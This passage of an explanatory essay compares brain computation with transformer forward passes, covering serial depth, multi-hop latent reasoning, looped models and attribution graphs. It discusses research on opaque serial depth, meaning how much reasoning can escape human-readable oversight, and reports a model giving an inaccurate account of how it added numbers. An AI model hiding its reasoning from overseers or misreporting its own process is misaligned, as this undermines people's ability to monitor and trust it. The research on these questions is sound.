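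Many such populations work at the same time. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each the result of a local computation on the image. The first visual area of the cortex then processes them in about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each. A single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can, so Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain needs so many cells just to average out noise.

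### A hundred steps in half a second

Someone who sees a photograph can say within about half a second whether it contains a dog. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used speeds like this to argue that the brain must work in parallel. If a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, then half a second leaves room for

$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms}} = 100$$

responses in a row. A computer program that recognises a picture one instruction at a time may need thousands or millions of instructions. The brain can only manage with a hundred if each step involves a great many neurons at once. Suppose that every neuron fires once a second on average. In half a second, the brain's synapses would then pass on about 50 trillion signals, some 5,000 times the number of operations that gpt-oss-120b performs for a token. (A synaptic signal and a multiplication are different things,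 so this compares only the counts.) A huge total with few steps in a row is therefore nothing peculiar to language models.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. Critics had used the hundred-step limit against that view. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this argument had no bearing on how the mind works, because absolute speed depends on the hardware, which is a matter of implementation and not of the algorithm. Their example was the VAX, a computer of the time that mostly ran serial algorithms even though almost the entire machine was electrically active at once. They added that nobody could be sure a neuron's firing was the right unit to count, and concluded that the limit "excludes nothing".

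This goes too far, because the limit does exclude some algorithms. Chater and Oaksford describe a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly moving 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this procedure would need a million steps, so people can't be using it. The limit still allows a great many other algorithms, including ones that process symbols in parallel.

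Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the number of steps depends on the unit. A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong compares this to pressing "print" on a computer, which is one step for the user but many for the machine, which has to print every letter. If a neuron does the work of seven layers of simple units, a hundred neural responses may amount to several hundred simpler steps. One step of thought, in turn, probably takes many neural responses. If someone needs two seconds to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, their neurons have time for about 400 responses in a row during those two steps of reasoning.

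The brain shows that a system can make quick, complicated judgements with few steps in sequence. Having only a few dozen layers therefore does not rule out reasoning in a language model.

### How parallel processes could share a result

Global neuronal workspace theory is a proposal about how separate processes in the brain can use one another's results. Bernard Baars suggested in 1988 that the brain consists largely of specialised processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. In his account, a shared workspace makes a small amount of information at a time available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, proposed that this workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres. These neurons occur throughout the brain but are most common in the prefrontal cortex and some other areas that don't specialise in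 a single sense.

If a person heard the Dallas question, various processes would identify the sounds, parse the sentence and retrieve facts about Dallas without the person noticing. Once "Texas" entered the workspace, the person could say it, remember it for a few seconds, picture the state on a map or recall its capital. Workspace theorists call this conscious access. The term refers to what a person can report and use, and doesn't address what the experience feels like.

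According to Dehaene and Naccache, one well-established sign of conscious access is a sudden change called ignition. A word flashed too briefly to notice causes a wave of activity in the brain's visual areas that soon dies away. If the word reaches awareness, the activity becomes self-amplifying after about 250 milliseconds, spreads across much of the brain and strengthens activity in the areas that first processed the word. Responses to a stimulus right at the threshold fall into two groups, those with ignition and those without.

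The workspace can also hold very little at once. People who concentrate on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume walk past, because the workspace is already full. Most estimates put the capacity of human working memory at three or four items.

The theory is contested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that it is not universally accepted, although the paper takes its central comparison from it. Rival accounts connect conscious access with thoughts about one's own mental states, or with a simplified model that the brain keeps of its own attention. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, also make the stronger claim that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, and many philosophers reject that. The comparison with language models needs much less. It needs only the claim that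 parallel processes feed a narrow stage where people handle a few contents at a time, which also has support from experiments on people doing two things at once. (Whether language models have anything like ignition or this limit on capacity is a matter for experiments on the models.)

A workspace would explain how several processes can access "Texas", but not how the brain moves from "Texas" to "Austin". In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) suggest a mechanism for such steps. Its units are productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Groups of neurons that stand for different productions compete, and each group's activity rises as evidence for its production accumulates. The first group to reach a threshold wins and changes the contents of working memory, which other neurons maintain by continuing to fire. The new contents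 then affect which production wins next.

They illustrate the idea with a task much like a two-hop question. A person sees a patch of moving dots in the centre of a screen and two more patches, one above and one below. If the central dots move up, the person has to judge the upper patch, and if they move down, the lower one. The person then looks in the direction that patch's dots are moving. In the proposed mechanism, the first decision activates neurons that store which patch matters, and these strengthen the signals from that patch. The stored result affects the second decision because of what it stands for, as the definition of a thought process requires.

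At the time, this theory had little direct evidence. Zylberberg and colleagues wrote that only a handful of studies had examined how neurons pass information from one operation to the next. A simulation with spiking neurons had run two tasks in sequence, but the second did not use the result of the first.

### Why is deliberate thought so slow?

Suppose people have to press a key when they hear a tone and say a word when they see a colour. If the colour appears just after the tone, they say the word late. The tasks use different senses and different muscles, so the delay must arise between perception and movement. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, can last hundreds of milliseconds. When another image quickly covers the second target, people often miss the target, an effect called the attentional blink. Zylberberg and colleagues take these effects as evidence that the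 steps of deliberate thought follow one another slowly, although each step involves massive parallel processing.

Zheng and Meister estimated the speed of human thought by working out how many different correct actions a person could have taken in a given time and converting this number into bits. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. One memory champion memorised the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives about 18 bits a second. Most of their other estimates lie between 5 and 50 bits a second.

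Meister told The Transmitter that information also enters the brain through the early stages of perception at about 10 bits a second, so slow fingers may not be what limits the typist. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded provide an example, because they inspect the cube before they start moving it. One record holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds of inspection, or 12 bits a second.

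The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour expresses, and they say that nobody has explained this gap. Much of it arises because the senses process information in parallel while central processing is serial, but this doesn't explain why central processing is serial. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a great advantage. One hypothesis is that nervous systems first evolved to steer an animal, which can only go in one direction at a time.

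The figure of 10 bits a second measures the information in behaviour that affects whether a task succeeds. By design, the method treats everything else, such as how hard a typist strikes a key, as noise. The figure therefore indicates little about how much processing the brain does to produce the behaviour. Similarly, choosing one of gpt-oss-120b's 201,088 tokens can convey at most 17.6 bits, but the model performs about ten billion operations to make that choice. Both systems produce a slow sequence of outputs through a great deal of parallel activity, but we can't tell from this whether the activity includes steps of reasoning.

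Deliberate thought isn't strictly serial either. When people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they finish adding, according to Zylberberg and colleagues. So if a model's intermediate steps overlapped in the same way, that wouldn't distinguish the model from a person.

### Do people know how they reached a conclusion?

People often give wrong explanations of their own reasoning with confidence. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants usually didn't notice the switch, an effect called choice blindness, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

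The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga observed something similar in patients after surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of their brains. One patient's right hemisphere saw a snow scene, while his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw. His left hand, which his right hemisphere controlled, picked out a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists use the word confabulation for explanations that people make up but sincerely believe.

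Dehaene and Naccache conclude that people have insight into their own thinking, but mostly when it is slow and serial. Even then, their insight has gaps. In experiments on the refractory period, people don't notice that their second response was late. A language model's account of how it solved a problem can also be false. For example, Claude's explanation of one answer included a calculation that left no trace in its activations. Such a false account doesn't prove that the model didn't reason, since people who reason also give false accounts, and a plausible account doesn't prove that it did, since the participants with the switched photographs gave plausible accounts too.

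### Brain and transformer side by side

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic unit** | About 10¹¹ neurons, each with complex processing of its own | Simple units; one cortical neuron may correspond to hundreds of them |
| **Where content lies** | Patterns across many neurons, perhaps with some specialised cells | Directions in the activations |
| **Repeated processing** | Signals return to the same neurons through loops | Signals pass through each layer once per forward pass |
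| **Short-term memory** | Sustained firing that fades; three or four items | Keys and values that stay unchanged in the cache |
| **Long-term memory** | Synapses change with experience | Weights stay fixed during a conversation |
| **Order of events** | One dimension: time | Two dimensions: layers and positions in the text |
| **Activity without input** | Continues at rest and during sleep | None until software starts a forward pass |

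People and language models differ considerably in memory. Someone who hears a long question must keep its parts active or lose them, while a language model can go back to the stored keys and values of every word. Dehaene and Naccache say that all past tokens are equally available to a model's attention. This is roughly right, but some layers read only recent tokens, and some models compress the cache. Attention also returns a weighted mixture of stored values, so exact storage doesn't guarantee exact recall. Good storage is no drawback for reasoning, since a mathematician who writes down a lemma reasons no less than one who keeps it in her head.

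A model's computation is ordered both by layer and by position in the text, which has no clear equivalent in the brain. Suppose a model works out "Texas" in layer 20 at the position of "Dallas". Higher layers can use the result at that position and, through attention, at later ones. But layer 5 can't use it at any position unless the model writes a token that expresses it and then reads that token from the bottom layer up. In the brain, a late result can return to an early stage of processing within a fraction of a second, as in ignition, when widespread activity strengthens the signals in the visual areas. A sequence of thoughts in a model could run up through the layers, along the text, or both at once, so researchers have to look in all of these directions.

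### Can layers stand in for loops?

A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself, as the brain does. If $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ the input and $f$ the operation that the network repeats, then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

After three steps, the state is $f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$. A network without loops can compute the same thing with three layers that each apply $f$. *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989) describes a procedure researchers use to train recurrent networks, which unfolds the loop into a stack that grows by one layer with each step. A deep enough stack can therefore do whatever a loop can do over any fixed number of steps. The layers of a transformer normally have different weights, but this is no obstacle in principle, since layers with identical weights are a special case.

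The equivalence holds only for a limited time. If one layer did the work of one 5-millisecond neural step, the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b would correspond to 180 milliseconds of brain activity, and the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to about 300. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that a forward pass is closer to a glance than to a minute's reflection. A loop can also keep running until it has solved a problem, whereas a stack stops after a fixed number of layers.

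Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth may imitate some of the brain's dynamics over time. They point out that writing also provides a loop, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. But they count the lack of self-driven activity as a key difference. A brain stays active in a dark, quiet room, and its spontaneous activity has patterns that sleep, anaesthesia and injury disrupt. A transformer runs only when software starts a forward pass. This is true even when a user asks a model to talk to itself with no particular task, although they consider the resulting text a partial analogue of a wandering mind.

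This difference seems real. It is a good reason to doubt that a model has an ongoing mental life between prompts, and it may matter for consciousness, but it doesn't show that a particular answer was produced without reasoning. Inspector Clouseau inferred that the butler was lying only because something the butler said prompted him to, and it would still have been an inference if Clouseau had fallen into a dreamless sleep straight afterwards.

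### What follows from the analogy

People think even though their individual neurons don't, so we can't conclude that a model doesn't think just because its individual operations don't. The analogy gives no further support to the claim that the model thinks, because many systems of neurons don't think either. The retina contains many millions of neurons, processes images in parallel and represents features of the scene, but nobody believes that it reasons about what it sees. A whole brain under deep anaesthesia still has its neurons and synapses, but the person isn't working anything out. Whether a brain is thinking depends on how its activity is organised at the time, so a general resemblance between brains and transformers is weak evidence that a transformer thinks.

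The evidence that people reason in steps is also indirect. We are confident that they do because of how they behave, what they tell us and what we notice in our own thinking, though our own introspection doesn't help us study a language model. Nobody has replaced the neural pattern for Texas with the one for California in someone's head and checked whether the person then answers "Sacramento". Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping conscious contents like this "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Researchers can record every activation in a language model and change any of them, so they can test for intermediate steps more directly than they can in a person.

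## How many steps in a row can one token's computation contain?

When gpt-oss-120b reads the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and predicts the next one, it performs about ten billion operations. The longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before is only about 2,500 operations long, and the rest run in parallel. This length is the model's serial depth, and it limits how long a thought process a single forward pass could contain.

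### From ten billion operations to a few thousand steps

Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps in a row. The first step adds the numbers in four pairs, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the last two. Similarly, a sum of *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. The matrix that produces the queries in one layer of gpt-oss-120b has about 11.8 million weights, so multiplying by it takes over 23 million operations. These make up 4,096 sums of 2,880 products each. No sum depends on another, so the whole multiplication takes about a dozen steps in a row.

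Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, extend this reasoning to a whole model. They work at Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, and want to know how much a model can work out before it has to write something that people can read. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

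$$\text{serial depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The first term covers the four large matrix multiplications that follow one another in a layer, and the second covers attention's sum over the text. The 17 covers smaller operations, such as comparing queries with keys. With 36 layers, a width of 2,880 and our eight-token prompt, the formula gives 36 × (48 + 3 + 17) = 2,448 steps. That is an average of about four million operations per step. With a full context of 131,072 tokens, the depth rises only to about 2,800, given that half of the layers attend to just 128 tokens. (These are rough figures, because the formula assumes a conventional feed-forward block without experts.)

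The number depends on what counts as a step, as it does for the brain's hundred-step limit. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood counted at most 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, who proposed the measure at Google DeepMind, counted 4,490 for the same model in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). The Redwood researchers count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, so two multiplications by fixed weights and an addition can merge into a single step. Both figures are upper bounds, since somebody might find a shorter way to compute the same thing. Comparisons between models made with the same method are more informative than the absolute numbers.

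Models that perform about the same number of operations per token can differ widely in serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran an automatic calculator on two such models: a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers and 11.4 billion active parameters, and Gemma 3 12B, which uses all of its roughly 12 billion parameters. The calculator gave 4,096 steps for the first and 11,268 for the second. It assumed a much shorter text for the first model, but text length has little effect on the result.

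Depth also grows slowly as models get larger. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model twice as deep typically has sixteen times as many active parameters. They estimated at most 17,000 steps for any open model that reasons in writing.

Many of these steps have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count because each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalisation procedure that takes about 100 steps, which adds 12,200. Each run works on just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure. Even one matrix multiplication takes a dozen steps, so a move from "Dallas" to "Texas" probably takes hundreds. The number of layers is a better guide to how many such moves could follow one another, which would be dozens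 at the very most.

### Constant-depth circuits

Computer scientists have long studied what a short sequence of steps can compute if each step can contain many operations at once. They model such computations as circuits, networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. With no limit on size, a shallow circuit could compute any function of its input, because it could store a table with the answer for every possible input. But for 100-bit inputs, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries, so theorists require the size to grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.

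TC⁰ is the class of tasks that circuits of this kind can do at a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input. Their threshold gates take in any number of bits and output 1 if enough of them are 1. Even at constant depth, such circuits can multiply two long numbers or sort a list.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do anything outside TC⁰ in one forward pass, according to Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The proof assumes limited precision. The number of bits in each activation may grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, which comes to a small multiple of 20 bits for a million tokens. At that precision, a threshold circuit can carry out each operation in a layer, including attention's sum over the whole text, in a constant number of steps. A model with 36 layers needs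 36 times that constant, which is still a constant. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider without making it deeper. (Depth grew slightly with length in the formula above only because its gates take two inputs each.)

One task this may exclude is working out, from a list of one-way streets, whether one can drive from one junction to another. A fast parallel method first finds which junctions are within two streets of each other, then within four, then within eight. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the town, so a large enough town needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out. Researchers believe that no method avoids this growth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as another example, where one has to choose the best series of actions when each action has uncertain effects. The belief that such tasks lie outside TC⁰ is widely shared, but nobody has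 proved it.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a correct answer to any particular question of ordinary length. A few rounds are enough for a town of twenty junctions. The same doubling trick would follow a chain of eight facts in three rounds, if all the facts were in the prompt. So the theorem doesn't explain why a model with dozens of layers might fail on a question with two or three hops.

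### How many hops can models manage without writing?

Models do fail on such questions. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They turned off written reasoning, so the models had to answer straight away.

In one test, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three models that the researchers discuss most, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, could name a point directly connected to a given one 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. Each point had three connections on average, so about eight points would typically be two connections away. A random guess would therefore be right about one time in seven, and some of the models did no better than that.

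The second test used chains of facts from Wikidata, an online database. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops, because one must first identify the director. In the first of three versions, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen other chains that used the same relations. In the second, the models had to recall the facts, and the researchers used only chains for which the model had answered each single-hop question correctly. In the third, the prompt gave the facts under their real names.

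| Hops | Invented names, facts in the prompt | Facts from memory | Real names, facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% | at least as easy as 6 hops |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less | at least as easy as 6 hops |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% | 36–71% |

With real names, accuracy also fell as the chains grew longer, so accuracy on the shorter chains in the last column was at least as high as the range shown for six hops. All three models still got at least 94% right at three hops with invented names.

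The version with invented names is the best evidence here that a forward pass can take several steps, because a model can't have memorised answers about people who don't exist. The researchers also removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. The decoys prevented a model from picking the only birth year in the prompt. The network test seems harder because each point leads to several others, whereas a chain has only one next link, and the question mentions its label.

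Memorisation is a greater problem when the facts come from training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it gives the right answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Pan and colleagues report that accuracy falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove such shortcuts. The filter in *ImplicitHop* is weaker, because two names can appear together in many texts without being linked in Wikidata, so even 37–64% may be too high.

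*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to rule out memorisation. The researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but they could succeed when one was real. No text in the original training data could have linked a made-up entity to the answer, so the models must have combined the facts when they succeeded. These models can take two steps without writing out the intermediate one, but they don't do so reliably.

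All these scores are lower bounds on what the models could do. Sheffield and colleagues note that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance without written reasoning, and that it's unclear whether models use their full ability when told to answer immediately.

### Do models use the depth they have?

If models failed because they ran out of layers, more computation without more depth shouldn't help. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested something close to this in *Reading Between the Dots*. They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, between a question and the place for its answer. The model computes a residual stream at each filler token, so it performs many more operations. But results still can't return to lower layers, so the longest path has the same number of layers however many filler tokens there are.

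Filler still improved accuracy. On a short series of equations in which each value depended on an earlier one, DeepSeek V3, with about 37 billion active parameters, went from 31% correct to 61%, and Kimi K2, with about 32 billion, went from 18% to 36%. On two-hop questions, such as naming the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70%. Brauer and colleagues also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

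DeepSeek V3 therefore had enough layers to answer many of the questions it got wrong without filler, and lacked something else. But filler raised its accuracy at adding two recalled numbers only from 21% to 24%, and scrambled filler helped less than orderly filler.

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the intermediate values appeared. This method applies the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens it favours there. Without filler, the equations' values appeared at the answer position in order of depth, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots, the values spread out across the dots but kept this order. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. This readout alone doesn't establish that each value caused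 the next, but the order is what one would expect if the model solved the equations step by step through its layers.

Some failures seem to come from a lack of layers, or at least of layers in the right place. In experiments by Biran and colleagues, models tended to identify the intermediate entity in a two-hop question in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When the first result came too late, the layers that could have used it had already run. The researchers report that copying a representation from a late layer back into an earlier one, and letting the model continue from there, corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

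This may also explain why models combine facts from the prompt better than facts from memory. Attention can look up a fact from the prompt at many layers, but a fact stored in the weights may be available only in the few layers that hold it. If the layers holding the second fact come before the first fact is available, the model can't use the second fact in the same pass. Having 36 or even 100 layers helps little if they hold the facts in the wrong order.

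Training also limits how models use their depth. Pan and colleagues cite research in which the amount of data needed to learn *k*-hop questions without written steps grew exponentially with *k*, although presenting easier questions first reduced that amount considerably. They also cite studies in which a task needed a minimum number of layers. Depth therefore sets a limit, but models often fail well before they reach it. The 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b are more than enough to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but whether the model takes those steps depends on what it learned.

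### Written tokens, loops and continuous thoughts

A model that writes its reasoning can go far beyond the depth of one pass. Each token that it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens lets gpt-oss-120b use up to 36,000 layers in a row. All the information that returns to the bottom has to pass through the chosen tokens, though. (Whether the written steps actually produce the answer is a separate question.)

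Other designs send vectors back instead. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Continuous thought, a method known as Coconut, feeds the model's final vector straight back into the first layer in place of the next token.

| Design | What returns to the first layer | Longest sequence for a model with 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
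| One ordinary forward pass | Nothing | 36 layers |
| Chain of thought, 1,000 tokens | Written tokens | 36,000 layers, with a token after every 36 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | The whole residual stream | 144 layers for each token |
| Continuous thought, 1,000 steps | The final vector | 36,000 layers without a written token |

Looping layers doesn't always add depth. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice, which leaves the depth about the same. They also describe a variant in which the loops share one key-value cache. This lets a late result at one token reach an early layer at the next, so the possible depth grows with every token.

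Xu and Sato compared written and unwritten reasoning mathematically. Their main result can be illustrated with a sixteen-player knockout tournament, which has fifteen matches in four rounds, and where all the matches in a round can take place at once. A model that reasons in writing can work out the winner one match at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the number of matches. A looped or continuous-thought model can handle a whole round at once, so its steps are proportional to the number of rounds. This advantage disappears when each part of a problem depends on the one before, as in some long calculations. The model must also be large enough to hold a whole round, and a loop can take much more computation than a written token because it processes the entire text again.

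Loops also take a transformer beyond TC⁰ in fewer steps than written reasoning does. If the number of loops may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, a looped transformer can do everything in a larger class called TC¹. A chain of thought with the same number of written steps stays within TC⁰. But written reasoning has an advantage because the model draws each token at random. Xu and Sato prove that this lets it estimate quantities such as the number of solutions to a puzzle in cases where the unwritten versions they study, which involve no chance, can't work them out.

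These results describe what a model could do with suitable weights, which training may not produce. But they show that reasoning in steps doesn't require words. A looped model could go through a long sequence of states, each causing the next, before it produces a token. Such a sequence could meet the definition of a thought process as well as a written one could, but it would be harder for people to check.

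Google's DiffusionGemma, an existing model of this sort, revises a whole stretch of text over many rounds and passes both the draft and vectors from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 steps in a row for a text of about 256,000 tokens, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If the vectors passed between rounds count as readable, DiffusionGemma's longest unreadable stretch drops to 23,571 steps. This lower figure matters for oversight because it describes how far people can follow the computation, but the model still takes the same number of steps.

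It is less clear whether the leading commercial models have changed. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) covered reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, is a looped model. A few days after the release, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described this architecture as a rumour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

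That statement is consistent with a real increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts modern frontier models at around 100 layers. A model two or three times as deep would compute each token through a few hundred layers in a row, while a continuous-thought model with 100 layers would reach 100,000 after a thousand steps.

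## Do the circuits found inside models carry out steps of reasoning?

A forward pass is long enough for several steps of reasoning, but a model might still answer without taking any. To check particular cases, researchers at Anthropic trace which features affected which others as the model produced a token. They have found short sequences of steps and rules of thumb applied in parallel, often both in the same answer.

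### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active when a model produced a token, with arrows showing how they affected one another.

The researchers start by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, because a single neuron in these blocks often responds to many unrelated things. The substitute is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers train it to reproduce the original outputs while keeping few features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. They label a feature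 mainly from texts in which it is active.

The researchers substitute these features for the feed-forward blocks to build a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. On text where an 18-layer research model was right but not very confident, its replacement chose the same next token only half of the time. When they study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

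With attention and normalisation held constant, the direct effects between features are linear. If $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is its connection to a later feature $t$, the arrow between them has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its arrows:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The later feature becomes active if its total input is above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas receives 6 from features for Dallas, 2 from features for the word "state" and −1 from an error term. Its total input is 7, mostly from the Dallas features.

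Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers calculate how much each feature influences the output along all paths and discard the weakest features. This typically removes nine tenths of the features but only a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features can remain, so the researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. They usually push a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence between features with the measured effects of ablations, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers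 later. Some of the checks on later features are weaker than they look because the procedure guarantees agreement up to a certain layer, so changes in the model's output are better evidence.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both the Texas features and the name-a-capital features then strengthen features for saying "Austin", and they also raise the probability of "Austin" directly.

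The model therefore combines two partial results. The interventions support this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features stayed about the same, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the name-a-capital features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

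The California features in the swap that produced "Sacramento" came from a separate run, in which the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The graph for that run had the same shape. Features from one question thus worked as input to the second step of another, as one would expect if that step can take different states and return their capitals. The researchers could also insert places that aren't US states, but for some of these they had to strengthen the inserted features. The step seems to be general, but it works most easily with the kind of input the prompt calls for.

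The same graph also has direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. In this run, the model reached Austin partly by going through Texas and partly through an association between Dallas and Austin that it learned in training.

The swap experiment shows that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes when the model runs undisturbed. During the swap, the Dallas features stayed active and still favoured "Austin", yet the model answered "Sacramento", so the shortcut was too weak to preserve the original answer. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough activation could overrule a route that matters a great deal in an ordinary run.

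### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways that run in parallel, rather than column by column as people do on paper.

Ameisen and colleagues found that a model adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other works out the last digit. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 together activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the only one close to 92. Once the last digit is known, any estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right number, and the method doesn't involve carrying.

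There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot a feature's activity on every one of them instead of guessing its meaning from examples. They also suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, which weakened the last-digit pathway but left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn that the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be partly luck, but the two pathways do respond separately.

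Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so the model had described a different algorithm from the one it used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, while the circuit that does the addition developed by a different process. People in the experiments on choice blindness also gave sincere reasons that weren't the real ones.

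The real algorithm looks less like reasoning than the invented one, but it still requires stages. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Writing $f(a, b)$ for the total input when the numbers are $a$ and $b$, we get

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

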